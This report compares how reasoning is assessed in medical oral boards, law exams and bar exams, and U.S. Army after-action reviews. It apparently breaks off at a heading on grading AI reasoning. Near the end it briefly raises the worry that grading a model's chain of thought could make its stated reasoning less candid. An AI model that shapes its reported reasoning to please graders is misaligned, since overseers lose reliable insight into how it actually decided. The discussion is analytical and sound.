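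Other boards have given up oral examinations only for a time. Obstetrics switched to a multiple-choice test during the pandemic. The board then used case lists only to admit candidates, not to score them, according to ABOG's *2020 Certifying Examination in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2020). Radiology moved to computer-based tests in the 2010s but will return to an oral exam in 2028, according to a board notice quoted in the forum thread *New DR oral board exam*.

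### New formats in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent change is in emergency medicine, where the American Board of Emergency Medicine has replaced its oral exam with a new Certifying Exam. More than 300 physicians took the first one between 9 and 12 March 2026. *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination* (Gottlieb, Holzman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The exam lasts two hours. Half of it consists of four 15-minute clinical cases, two on clinical decisions and two on prioritizing tasks. The other half consists of six ten-minute stations, a format known as an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates carry out a procedure, use ultrasound, reassess a patient, break bad news, manage a conflict and show that they can communicate with patients.

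The board wanted to test skills that the oral had largely missed. When consultants interviewed 29 people who employ or work alongside emergency physicians, poor communication and inability to lead a team came up as reasons for dismissal. But the new exam samples less clinical reasoning. Candidates still talk through their decisions with an examiner in the clinical cases, as the American Board of Emergency Medicine's *The Certifying Exam* explains, but there are four cases, compared with seven encounters in the virtual oral. Given case specificity, that is a real loss unless the other stations also draw out a good deal of reasoning.

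So far, the evidence for the new examination is about its content. In June 2025, 30 certified physicians who volunteer for the board took part in a practice run as candidates or examiners. Most rated the cases as accurate and relevant. The clinical decision cases were rated slightly lower than the others. Candidates judged them completely accurate in 18 of 27 ratings and not accurate in two. Gottlieb and colleagues present this as early evidence, and it can't show whether people who pass treat patients better.

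Anaesthesiology has changed less. Keegan and colleagues compared 3,462 first-time candidates examined in person with 2,959 examined by video. The video group averaged 2.96 logits and the in-person group 2.86, a negligible difference, and examiners were about equally strict in both formats. The American Board of Anesthesiology now examines in person again. According to its *Begin Certification*, candidates take seven OSCE stations alongside the oral, and in 2027 the board will try out an eighth, on airway management or teamwork, whose score won't count.

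### Oral results and later license actions

If oral examinations measure something important, doctors who fail them should do worse in practice. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations*, tested this by looking for license actions against 49,278 physicians who began anaesthesiology training between 1971 and 2011. In a license action, a state board revokes or restricts a doctor's license or imposes another penalty. By May 2014, 2,142 of the physicians had received at least one license action.

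The table's hazard ratios compare how quickly each group received first actions with how quickly the best performers did. The analysis adjusted for sex and for whether the physician studied medicine in the United States.

| Examination record | Physicians | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both at the first attempt | 28,300 | 1 (comparison group) |
| Passed both, but repeated at least one | 13,388 | 1.19 to 1.59, depending on which (range of estimates) |
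| Passed only the written | 1,842 | 3.51 (2.87–4.29) |
| Passed neither | 3,036 | 3.60 (3.14–4.13) |

Physicians who had passed only the written examination had about the same risk as those who had passed neither. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the oral examination assesses something important that the written one does not fully capture.

Studies in other specialties found similar patterns. Among 44,290 surgeons who attempted certification, those who never obtained it received severe license actions at a rate of 2.49 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 0.77 for certified surgeons. Surgeons who got further through the sequence of exams had fewer actions. In emergency medicine, *Association between American Board of Emergency Medicine certification performance* (Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found hazard ratios of 1.81 for physicians who needed several attempts and 3.19 for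 those who never became certified. Neither comparison separates trouble with the oral exam from trouble with the written one.

An earlier emergency medicine study, *Association between the American Board of Emergency Medicine Oral Certifying Examination* (Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues, 2024), examined the oral alone and followed 34,871 physicians. Of those who passed at the first attempt, 1.0% later received a severe action, compared with 2.3% of those who failed at least once. After adjustment for sex and age at graduation, the odds were 2.21 times as high for those who had failed. The study did not adjust for written scores, although these correlate only modestly with oral scores (0.33). Because nearly 98% of those who failed never received a severe action, a failure is weak evidence about any one doctor.

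### What else could explain the link

In the anaesthesiology study, some of the association may arise because discipline kept physicians from passing the oral. Candidates for oral boards generally need an unrestricted license, as Rowe and colleagues note. Zhou and colleagues counted disciplinary actions from the start of clinical training, and their "passed only the written" group includes anyone who did not pass the oral, for whatever reason. A physician who passed the written test and then lost his license over drug use might never have been allowed to sit the oral. The study would record him as a physician without an oral pass who was later disciplined, even though the discipline came first. The 2024 emergency medicine study is less vulnerable to this problem because it excluded physicians who never attempted the oral, and the first severe action came on average 15.8 years after residency.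 Its association is also smaller, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute that to this problem alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the written test because Zhou and colleagues knew only whether physicians had passed it, not their scores. Physicians who fail the oral may well have had lower written scores, in which case those scores would already have partly predicted the license actions. Zhou and colleagues note that in internal medicine, which has no oral, higher written scores were associated with fewer license actions. The American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Recertification Exam Performance Associated With Subsequent Loss of License Actions* reports a similar link for surgeons' written recertification exam. A better study would compare doctors with equal written scores and different oral scores.

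Poor performance in training could lead both to a failed oral and to later discipline. Zhou and colleagues had training reports for 44% of their physicians. Those with an unsatisfactory report had nearly three times the risk of a disciplinary action, but adjusting for the reports changed the main findings about the examinations little. That makes training performance a less likely explanation, but other differences remain. For example, doctors without a certificate may end up in worse-run hospitals, where trouble is more likely.

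License actions are also a strange measure of reasoning. Substance use was the most common reason for the more serious actions against anaesthesiologists. The association with examination results held when Zhou and colleagues excluded those cases, but many of the remaining actions were for breaking licensing rules, such as failing to disclose information. In emergency medicine, only 17 of 372 severe actions were for substandard care. Reisdorff and colleagues suggest that the oral examination detects restraint and reflective thought, which may also keep doctors out of trouble. That is plausible, but an examination could predict misconduct for that reason without measuring diagnostic reasoning well. Board employees or directors helped write both papers, and boards have an interest in showing that their examinations work.

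### Examiner bias

In a face-to-face exam, the examiner learns the candidate's sex, race and accent as well as hearing their answers. Rowe and colleagues cite research in which candidates from minority ethnic groups, and women who were married with children when they began training, were less likely to pass at the first attempt. *US Medical Licensing Exam Performance* found no significant association between surgeons' sex or race and passing the oral, but only 31 of its 221 candidates failed, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Examiner bias could explain unequal pass rates, but so could differences in training or in time to prepare.

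The basic Rasch model can't show whether an examiner is biased against a particular group, because it gives each examiner a single severity for all candidates. An examiner who is harsh only towards candidates with foreign accents would be rated slightly strict overall, and the correction would also raise the scores of candidates they had marked fairly. Statisticians can add a term for each combination of examiner and group, which identifies examiners who treat a group differently than their colleagues do. But if all the examiners share a prejudice, its effect will look like a difference in the candidates' ability even in the extended model.

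According to the ICEnet Blog, the emergency medicine board plans to have several people score the cases it considers most open to implicit bias, along with a random sample of the rest. Extra scorers will catch individual lapses, but not a prejudice they all share. Scoring some answers from transcripts that hide the candidate's name and voice would test for bias more directly.

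## Marking legal reasoning on paper and under questioning

Law schools usually mark examinations anonymously, so the marker doesn't learn the candidate's sex, race or accent. Writing style can still sway the mark, as the law professor Eric Posner acknowledges in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* A bigger difference from medicine is that many legal questions have no single right answer. Whether a patient has a blood clot is a matter of fact, but whether a shopkeeper took "reasonable care" is a matter of judgement, and competent lawyers defend opposite conclusions in a lawsuit. Law examiners can therefore give most of the marks for the analysis.

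AI researchers face the same difficulty when they test models on law. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a Stanford study in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. The models won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The researchers used the professors' preferences instead of an answer key because, as co-author Sarath Sanga remarks, law often has no right answer.

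### Two answers to one question

In an invented exam question, Lena mops the floor of her café and puts a warning sign at the front door. Omar comes in by the side door, reading his phone, slips and breaks his wrist. A notice on the side door reads "Staff only", but Lena knows that regulars use it. Omar sues. Lawyers call this an issue-spotting question because the student has to work out which legal issues the story raises. These include whether Lena took reasonable care and whether Omar's own carelessness should reduce his compensation.

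On the first issue, the examiner thinks Omar has the better case. Priya agrees, but writes only that Lena was negligent because she knew customers used the side door. Sam begins with the rule that people must take the care a reasonable person would take, given how likely and serious an injury is and how much trouble it would be to prevent. He argues for Omar that Lena knew about the regulars and that a second sign would have cost almost nothing. He then argues for Lena that she warned everyone who used the public entrance and told customers to keep out of the other one. He decides narrowly for Lena, because a shopkeeper can expect adults to obey a clear notice. He loses a mark for not explaining why she could still expect that after watching regulars ignore the notice.

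| | Available | Priya | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States the rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses facts that help Omar | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uses facts that help Lena | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighs the two sides | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 9 |

Grading by outcome would have passed Priya and failed Sam. But a lawyer could use Sam's answer to advise either party, while Omar's lawyer, relying on Priya's, would be unprepared for Lena's best argument.

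Some legal questions have clear answers. If the law gives Omar two years to sue and he waits three, he normally loses, and an examiner can fairly deduct marks for missing that. *Judgment Calls in Grading Law School Exams*, a law professor's blog post, describes a hypothetical question with one issue that has a clear answer and one that doesn't, along with ten answers that are hard to mark. One student reaches the correct result because two mistakes cancel out. Another misunderstands a basic rule and gets everything wrong as a result, but reasons excellently from there. A third says every argument, weak or strong, "may apply" and never reaches a conclusion. The professor grades these answers by asking how far he would trust the writer as a fellow lawyer, rather than by using a checklist. That question suits the purpose of the grade, but two professors may answer it differently for the same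 student.

### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Sam's answer follows the order that American law students learn as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. The application is where the student connects the rule to the facts, and it carries six of the ten marks above. The order helps students to avoid leaving out a step and helps markers to find each one. It can also become a template:

"The issue is whether Lena was negligent. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. Here, Lena failed to take reasonable care, because a reasonable person would have acted differently. Therefore, Lena was negligent."

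This paragraph would earn 4 out of 10, one more than Priya's answer, even though it uses no facts about the wet floor. Its third sentence looks like application but only repeats the rule with Lena's name in it. The paragraph would fit a car crash equally well if the name were changed. An examiner can prevent such a score by giving marks for the rule and the conclusion only when the application uses the facts, which would cut the paragraph's score to 1. A student could then list facts without weighing them, so the examiner must give marks for weighing only when the student explains why one fact matters more than another.

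### Changing the facts

Unlike a marker, a professor in class can ask Sam why the notice still mattered. In the Socratic method, a traditional way of teaching in American law schools, the professor asks a student to explain a court's decision, then changes a fact and asks whether the result should change too. Students face the same kind of question in moot court, where they argue an invented appeal before a panel of lawyers, professors or judges.

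Suppose a student representing Omar argues that Lena was careless because she knew regulars used the side door. A judge asks what would happen if Lena had bought the café that morning and had never seen anyone use the door. This removes the student's main reason. The student could concede that Omar would probably lose, or give a separate reason, such as that a careful buyer would have asked about the doors. If she insists that nothing changes, her conclusion did not depend on the reason she gave. The judge might also change a detail that should make no difference, such as which wrist Omar broke. Or he might take her principle further than she intended, and ask whether Lena must also put warning signs in her storeroom if a notice is never enough.

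These questions test whether reasons support a conclusion, but they can't show whether the reasons are faithful. Moot court organisers assign each student a side, and students who argue for Omar in one round may argue for Lena in the next, so their arguments need not explain what they believe. This is acceptable for an advocate, whose job is to make the best case for a client, but a judge's reasons are supposed to be the reasons for the decision. Researchers have also changed the facts of cases in experiments on judges' written reasons.

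Marking fairly is harder under questioning, because one student may get an easy panel and another a hostile one. To make marks comparable, an examiner could prepare three changes to the facts in advance and put the same three to every student. This also works on paper if students hand in their first answer before they see the changes.

### Bar essays and performance tests

American lawyers need a license from the state in which they practise, and most earn it by passing a written bar examination. Most states have used the Uniform Bar Examination, produced by the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, 30% from six half-hour essays, and 20% from two 90-minute performance tests. In a performance test, candidates receive a file of facts and the relevant law and produce a piece of legal work. The Legal Writing Institute's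 examples include a letter to a client, a contract provision and a plan for questioning a witness. Because candidates have the law in front of them, they are less likely to give a poor answer because they forgot it.

Each state marks its own candidates' essays and performance tests. Gundersen (2015), who now heads the NCBE, describes how graders calibrate, or align their standards, before marking begins. They all mark the same ten or more papers, compare marks and settle their differences, then repeat this with another ten and, if necessary, a third set. When there are hundreds of papers, she suggests slipping a few of the same ones into every grader's pile to check that standards haven't drifted. *It's All Relative* (Gundersen, 2016) reports that graders at the NCBE's training workshop sometimes have to defend their marks aloud, especially when a mark is out of line with the others.

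Graders in this system rank papers against one another. On a scale from 1 to 6, the best answers in the pile get a 6 even if none of them covers every point. The NCBE advises graders to use the whole scale, because a question on which nearly everyone gets a 4 has almost no effect on who passes. The examiners then convert the totals to the scale of the multiple-choice test:

scaled score = M + S × (raw score − raw average) ÷ raw standard deviation

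M and S are the average and standard deviation of the state's multiple-choice scores. If M is 140 and S is 15, a candidate whose written total is one standard deviation above the state's average gets 155. The conversion protects candidates who get harder essays or sit the exam in a state that grades more strictly. It also lets the written half of the exam rank candidates within a state but not raise or lower the state's average. Gundersen defends the conversion on the grounds that the two halves correlate above 0.80 after allowing for their imperfect reliability. That supports it for large groups, but if a change in teaching improved only written analysis, the average written score would stay the same from one year to the next.

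### The NextGen bar examination

The NCBE first gave its replacement, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, in the last week of July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 candidates completed it in ten states and territories. Another 647 in Washington State could not take it because of a technical failure at the convention centre in Yakima. According to Hill's *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (2026), Washington held a make-up exam for 171 candidates on 3 September and offered the others admission without an exam. The NCBE expects 52 jurisdictions to have adopted the exam by July 2028.

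NextGen covers seven skills, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation as well as spotting and analysing issues. The change in marking matters more for this report. The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* (2024) explains that graders now apply one fixed standard everywhere instead of ranking answers within a state. If a whole year's candidates reason better, their marks can now rise. Graders have annotated sample answers that show why each earned its score. Two graders mark each written answer independently, and a further procedure settles large disagreements.

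A fixed standard depends more on whoever wrote the marking guide. Posner observes that detailed rubrics make grading more consistent but leave less room to credit a creative or unexpected answer, a problem that also affects rubrics in AI training. If the guide for Lena's case lists only arguments about signs, a student who argues that she should have mopped after closing time may get no marks for it. The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* (2026) reports that agreement between graders "remained strong" in a full trial in January 2026, but gives no figure. Agreement would not reveal that an argument was missing from the guide, since two graders who follow the same guide will both refuse the mark.

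### Portfolios of supervised work

Since 2024, Oregon has let candidates earn a law license without taking a bar examination. Candidates work for 675 hours under an experienced lawyer and assemble a portfolio that includes at least eight pieces of legal writing and evidence of client meetings and negotiations. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio. *Bar Examination* (2025) discusses supervised routes like Oregon's alongside new state examinations in California, Nevada and Utah.

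A portfolio samples more of a lawyer's work than two performance tests do, and the work has real consequences. It shares the weaknesses of surgeons' case defenses, especially if candidates can choose which memos to submit. It also has its own weakness, because much of a finished memo may come from a supervisor's corrections or an AI tool. Examiners could check by asking for the first draft, or by changing a fact in the memo and having the candidate explain what advice would follow. Oregon's route is too new to judge by its lawyers' long-term records.

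### How far markers agree

The most informative experiment on agreement between law markers is reported in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968). Klein and Hart put the same one-hour question into the contracts examination at 16 law schools. Each school's professor contributed five answers, and all 16 professors marked all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the reliability of one professor's mark, was 0.58. Roughly speaking, 58% of the variation in marks came from differences between the answers and the rest from differences between the markers.

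Klein and Hart called this high agreement. The average of all 16 professors' marks was highly reliable, at 0.96, but students normally get only one marker. By the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to markers instead of cases, the reliability would be 0.73 with two professors and 0.81 with three. This is a good reason for NextGen to use a second grader, but as with oral boards, extra graders can't make up for too few questions.

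Some of the professors' agreement may have come from features other than legal reasoning. Their average marks correlated at 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with handwriting quality. Two people with no legal training also marked the papers, and their average marks correlated at 0.63 with the professors'. Someone could therefore predict a good deal of the mark without knowing any law. These figures don't prove that the professors rewarded padding, because long answers often contain more analysis and lay readers can recognise a clear argument. Repeating the experiment with answers of equal length would help to separate the effect of length from that of analysis.

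Newer evidence comes from AI graders. In *Grading Machines* (2026), Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues had a language model mark examinations that professors had already marked. With a detailed rubric, its marks correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93, and in some cases the two agreed almost as closely as a professor's first marks agreed with the same professor's later ones. A good rubric can evidently make one professor's judgement repeatable, but that doesn't show the judgement was right. Posner, a co-author, thinks every answer has a range of reasonable grades.

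### Whether the scores predict good lawyering

Testing whether these marks predict good lawyering requires a way to measure it. Shultz and Zedeck (2009), in *Identification, Development and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering*, spent nine years building one. They interviewed lawyers, judges, clients, students and professors, and drew up 26 factors that make a lawyer effective. Analysis and reasoning is one, and others include negotiation, listening, practical judgement and managing stress. They collected about 715 examples of good and bad conduct, and used ratings from more than 2,000 graduates to produce a scale for each factor. Then 1,100 graduates of two Californian law schools took a set of tests, and they, their supervisors and their peers submitted over 4,000 appraisals of the graduates' work.

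The law school admission test (LSAT), a test of reading and reasoning, predicted first-year law grades fairly well, with a correlation of 0.42. Shultz and Zedeck found in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* that it predicted only eight of 26 factors in lawyer effectiveness, with no correlation above 0.15. An index combining LSAT scores with college grades had a correlation of 0.11 with analysis and reasoning, the factor it should have predicted best. A questionnaire about past experience and habits did better, with a correlation of 0.38 across all 26 factors.

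This work tested measures used for admission to law school, although people often cite it against law examinations. The graduates had also all been admitted to law school and finished it, and correlations shrink when the weakest candidates are missing. The questionnaire might lose its advantage in real admissions. The graduates knew their answers were for research only, whereas an applicant asked how often she attends extra workshops has a reason to exaggerate.

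A study of 524 recently licensed lawyers in Nevada compared their first-attempt bar exam scores with ratings on Shultz and Zedeck's scales from supervisors, peers, judges and the lawyers themselves. The researchers concluded that the exam is not "a robust indicator" of a good lawyer, according to UC Law SF, a law school in San Francisco. For each score, the table gives the largest share of the variation in any group's ratings that the score could explain.

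| Bar examination score | Variation in ratings explained, at most |
|---|---|
| Whole examination | 12% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 10% |
| Performance test | 3% |
| Essays on legal subjects | 2% |

The researchers' conclusion is somewhat harsh on the whole examination, since 12% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, close to that of Shultz and Zedeck's questionnaire. It is well founded for the essays and performance test, which test written reasoning and predicted the ratings worst. One likely cause is that a score based on a handful of essays is unreliable, which weakens any correlation. The ratings have problems too, because the lawyers nominated their own raters, only 37% of those invited took part, and nobody could rate candidates who never obtained a license.

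Law has no study as informative as the anaesthesiology one on oral exam results and license actions. Kinsler (2017) found that discipline was twice as common among Tennessee lawyers who needed two attempts at the bar exam as among those who needed only one. That comparison doesn't separate essays from multiple-choice questions, and discipline is as poor a measure of reasoning in law as in medicine. Results at work are also harder to use than in medicine, because many disputes settle in private and a good lawyer with a weak case usually loses.

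Washington's failed examination has created an unusual comparison group. As many as 476 people could enter practice there without an exam, alongside the 171 who took the make-up. The two groups chose their own routes, so they may differ in other ways. Comparing their disciplinary records would also take far too long, because about a quarter of 1% of American lawyers are publicly disciplined in a year, which would mean roughly one case a year among the 476. Having supervisors rate their work without knowing which route they took would give an answer sooner.

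## Reviewing military decisions after the event

After a military exercise, the U.S. Army holds a discussion called an after-action review, which covers both reasoning and results and does not grade individuals. Both sides can explain how they planned to win because colleagues play the enemy, whereas opponents in a lawsuit normally don't tell each other their plans even afterwards.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (Training Circular 25-20) dates from 1993. Its current successor is Training Circular 7-0.1, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

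### Four parts and a facilitator

The U.S. Army's main training manual, *FM 7-0* (2021), divides the review into four parts. Participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task next time. They discuss why things happened mostly in the third part. Participants compare their performance with the commander's intent and with a written standard for each task, so a unit that wins its battle can still find that it fell short.

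A leader from the unit or an outside observer runs the discussion as facilitator. During the exercise, the facilitator takes notes with times, places and names. Afterwards, the facilitator asks open questions, because yes-or-no questions tend to put soldiers on the defensive, and speaks only when necessary. The U.S. Army does not want facilitators to tell soldiers what was good or bad, but facilitators must make sure the discussion brings out mistakes. At the end, the facilitator leaves so the unit can talk in private.

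### One exercise from start to finish

The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) gives a short example of a squad that destroys an enemy observation post and then reviews the fight, using pinecones to represent its members. The details below are invented.

Sergeant Reyes leads two small teams through a wood to find the enemy. If the lead team meets anyone, it is to take cover and open fire while the second team circles round, out of sight, and attacks from the side. At the edge of a clearing, the lead team spots two enemy soldiers at a post. Reyes sends the second team to the left, across the clearing, and it destroys the post without losing anyone, so he would get full marks if graded on the outcome.

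The review begins with one of the team leaders restating the plan, including the requirement to stay out of sight. The soldiers then go through the fight in order, each moving a pinecone. A rifleman from the second team says that they were in the open for most of a minute. The enemy machine gunner says he never saw them, because he was clearing a jam.

The squad then discusses what was right or wrong, and agrees that the lead team opened fire quickly and that the route was dangerous. The facilitator asks Reyes what he knew about the ground when he chose the route. He says his map showed a marsh on the right. A soldier in the lead team had walked along the edge of the marsh and found it dry, but Reyes never asked. Going left was defensible given the information he had, but he was wrong to choose before asking the people who could see the ground.

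The squad decides that next time the lead team will report on the terrain as well as the enemy, and makes the team's leader responsible for that. It repeats the attack in the afternoon, against a gunner whose weapon works.

Without the gunner's account, the squad might have concluded that crossing the clearing was a good idea. The U.S. Army considers the opposing side's view critical to finding out why a unit succeeded or failed. In a formal review, the enemy commander explains his plan using the same map or model.

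Soldiers' memories of a fight can still conflict. At the Army's large training centres, weapons fire laser pulses, sensors on soldiers and vehicles register hits, and instruments track movements. Facilitators can replay the battle to show where the second team was and for how long. A replay can correct the rifleman's guess of "most of a minute", but it can't show why Reyes went left, so the squad has to rely on the reasons he gives.

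### Keeping the review apart from grades

The U.S. Army told facilitators in 2013 to announce at the start that the review "does not evaluate success or failure". Under the 2021 manual, they should concentrate on what went wrong, not who was responsible. If they have to identify someone, they should say "the platoon leader" instead of the person's name. The U.S. Marine Corps warns evaluators not to embarrass a unit's leader in front of the troops.

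These rules protect candour. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, cite research on workplace appraisals showing that raters are less accurate when they know administrative decisions depend on their ratings, and that people who expect a rating to be used against them become defensive and share less. Only Reyes could say for certain what he had considered before he chose the route, and a sergeant who expected to be graded would have had a reason to keep it to himself.

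In practice the separation is incomplete. According to the U.S. Army, commanders use the results of reviews to help assess a unit's performance, and its 2025 announcement describes the review as a primary tool for assessing proficiency. Marine Corps administrative staff who follow Semper Admin's procedure *AAR Conduct and Documentation* upload the report of each review as a "performance evaluation checklist". An assessment of a squad is not formally a grade for its sergeant, but a commander who reads that the squad crossed a clearing in full view knows that the sergeant gave the order.

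### Whether reviews improve performance

Outside the armed forces, people usually call these reviews debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. On average, scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without one (Cohen's d = 0.67).

The reported 25% improvement matches the number of percentile points by which an average performer would rise. With a d of 0.67, an average person in the group that had a debrief would outperform about 75% of those who had none, instead of 50%. The figure does not mean that they would hit 25% more targets.

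The true effect may be smaller. Three studies had very large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54 standard deviations. Studies that used objective measures averaged 0.58, compared with 1.07 for those that used subjective ratings, possibly because some raters expected debriefed teams to do better. Many of the studies also did not assign people at random. Even so, an improvement of half a standard deviation is a good result for discussions that lasted 18 minutes on average.

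Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect size (d) of 0.79. They also counted outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier findings. The table compares their findings on the features of a review with the earlier ones. It relies on the description of their findings in QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies.

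| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | d of 0.75 with one and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams did better leading themselves; individuals did better with an expert |
| Video or other objective record | Little difference (0.66 with multimedia aids, 0.62 without) | Helped, though less necessary when an expert led an individual's review |
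| Structure | Inconclusive, with only one unstructured sample | Made little difference |
| Length | No significant relationship | More than 20 minutes helped individuals more than teams |

The two analyses appear to conflict over facilitators, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had too few reviews without a facilitator to settle the question. A randomised trial from 2026, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, also found no significant advantage for a facilitator. Teamwork scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of nearly a point in either direction.

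The focus of a debrief may also matter. For team debriefs about teamwork, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size (d) of 1.20 in studies that measured the team's performance and 0.41 in studies that measured individuals. Without two of the extreme studies, the 1.20 falls to 0.55, which removes most of the gap.

Neither set of figures is evidence that a review works better when nobody is graded. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli defined a debrief as having a developmental purpose, which excluded performance appraisals. The Army's case for separating reviews from grading therefore rests on the research about appraisals and on its own experience.

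### Tactical decision games

A tactical decision game needs only a map and a few lines of text, whereas a full exercise takes weeks to plan and gives each officer few decisions to make. The instructor describes the situation, gives the players a few minutes to decide, and then has one of them issue orders as if to real troops. The player explains the orders, the others criticise them, and the instructor may add a surprise, such as a blocked bridge, to see whether the plan still works. Armed forces have used such games for generations, and the *Marine Corps Gazette* has long printed them.

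The players don't fight the battle, so good luck, such as an enemy machine gun jamming, can't rescue a bad plan. They must give reasons that other officers find convincing, as students do in moot court. The weakness is that instructors may praise different plans, and the discussion produces no score for comparing officers.

Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Institute tried to produce one. From interviews and studies of expert tacticians they drew up eight themes that good commanders keep in mind:

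- the mission and the higher commander's intent
- an enemy who thinks
- the terrain
- all the forces and equipment available
- timing
- the bigger picture
- how the battle is likely to develop
- contingencies

The training programme Think Like a Commander shows officers two- to four-minute films of complicated tactical situations. After each film, the officer lists what a commander should consider before deciding. Expert tacticians have identified about 24 such considerations for each film. An officer who names 12 of 24 scores 50%, whatever he would have decided to do.

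In *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance* (2007), Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz gave three of these problems to 143 officers, from lieutenants to lieutenant colonels, and had two raters score the answers. Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did significantly better overall. Among officers who had not served there, scores rose steadily with rank. Captains and majors who had deployed scored about as well as lieutenant colonels, but deployment made no difference among lieutenants.

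A valid measure of tactical thinking should produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. The Army did not send officers to war at random, so those who went may already have been better tacticians. If the experts who wrote the considerations were mostly senior, scores may rise with rank partly because senior officers think alike. Given case specificity, three problems are too few to judge an individual officer, although they can show differences between groups.

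Shadrick and Lussier, in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program*, found that the training significantly improved officers' ability to identify critical information. Shadrick and colleagues suggested that such training may develop this skill more effectively than experience in the field or in simulators. That comparison gives the training an advantage, because officers who had taken it had already practised the task used to test them.

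The score can also rise without any improvement in decisions, because an officer who has memorised the eight themes can look for something to write under each one. If he does the same in battle, the training has worked. But he might list "dry ground on the right" and still send his team across the clearing, and a test that doesn't require a decision would not detect this. The test would be harder to pass by recitation if officers also had to give an order after the list and then state the considerations that determined it.

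### Hindsight

In nearly every after-action review, everyone present knows how the fight ended, a problem that decision games avoid. Besides outcome bias, reviewers suffer from hindsight bias, which makes the result seem to have been predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by having students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some that the British had won and told others nothing about the result. Those told of the victory judged that the facts had made it more than 50% likely, while the others put its likelihood at about a third.

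If the enemy's machine gun had worked and hit four of Reyes's soldiers, the squad would probably say that anyone could have seen the danger, and the marsh on his map would sound like an excuse. The usual order of a formal review makes this reaction more likely. The enemy commander explains his plan near the beginning, so participants already know where the enemy was when they ask whether their own leader guessed sensibly.

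Two practices that the U.S. Army recommends for other reasons can help. Facilitators' timed notes can show which reports had reached Reyes when he made his choice. Leaders can also schedule a review in the middle of an exercise, for example just after the commander has issued orders, as the Army suggests. If the facilitator writes down the commander's reasons at that point, the unit can check later explanations against them, just as orthopaedic examiners can check a surgeon's explanation against the office note.

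### Reports that satisfy the system

Hindsight bias can mislead reviewers who are trying to find out what happened. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the U.S. Army War College, describes a different failure, false reporting by officers. Wong and Gerras talked to officers about the many tasks that the Army requires units to complete and certify. An earlier study by Wong had found that company commanders had 256 days a year available for training and 297 days of mandatory requirements. Since nobody could do all of it, officers decided which tasks to carry out properly and which only to report as done. In one example, a squad picked its brightest soldier to take an online course nine times, so that every member had a certificate.

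Wong and Gerras argue that officers had become "ethically numb" to such reports. Their evidence comes from conversations, so it shows how the practice works but not how common it is. They were also writing mostly about compliance reports rather than after-action reviews, though a review can become a compliance report too. In its fact sheet *After Action Reviews*, Army Operational Knowledge Management asks units whether they hold reviews only because others expect it, and borrows the management writer Peter Senge's phrase "sterile technique" for the result. A unit that must upload a checklist after every event has an obvious reason to write one that will cause no trouble, whether or not it held a useful discussion.

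### If the review became a score

If the Army graded Reyes on his choice of route, using what he said in the review, he could claim that the ground on the right had looked even wetter than the map suggested. Nobody could disprove this from the replay, which shows only where people went. The soldier who knew the marsh was dry might keep quiet to protect his sergeant. Reyes would get a better grade for his reasoning, and the lead team would keep failing to report ground conditions.

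The score would still reflect whatever the instruments recorded, but it would lose what only the participants could supply. That includes admissions of what they had overlooked, which are the best evidence about reasoning that a review produces. Some AI developers are reluctant to reward a model's chain of thought because of a similar worry.

Leaving reviews ungraded also has a drawback, because a squad can discuss its mistakes frankly every week and keep making them. The Army has to know which units are ready to fight, so it runs separate evaluations in which outsiders judge a unit against the written standards. These evaluators can put Reyes's squad in front of another clearing a few weeks later and see whether he asks about the ground before he chooses a route, without needing him to admit anything.

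The training centres could also test how much grading reduces candour. Commanders would tell a randomly chosen half of the platoons that a report of their review will go into their leaders' files, and tell the other half that it will not. Researchers would then list the mistakes visible in the replays and count how many each platoon raised without prompting.

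## Grading an AI model's reasoning step by step

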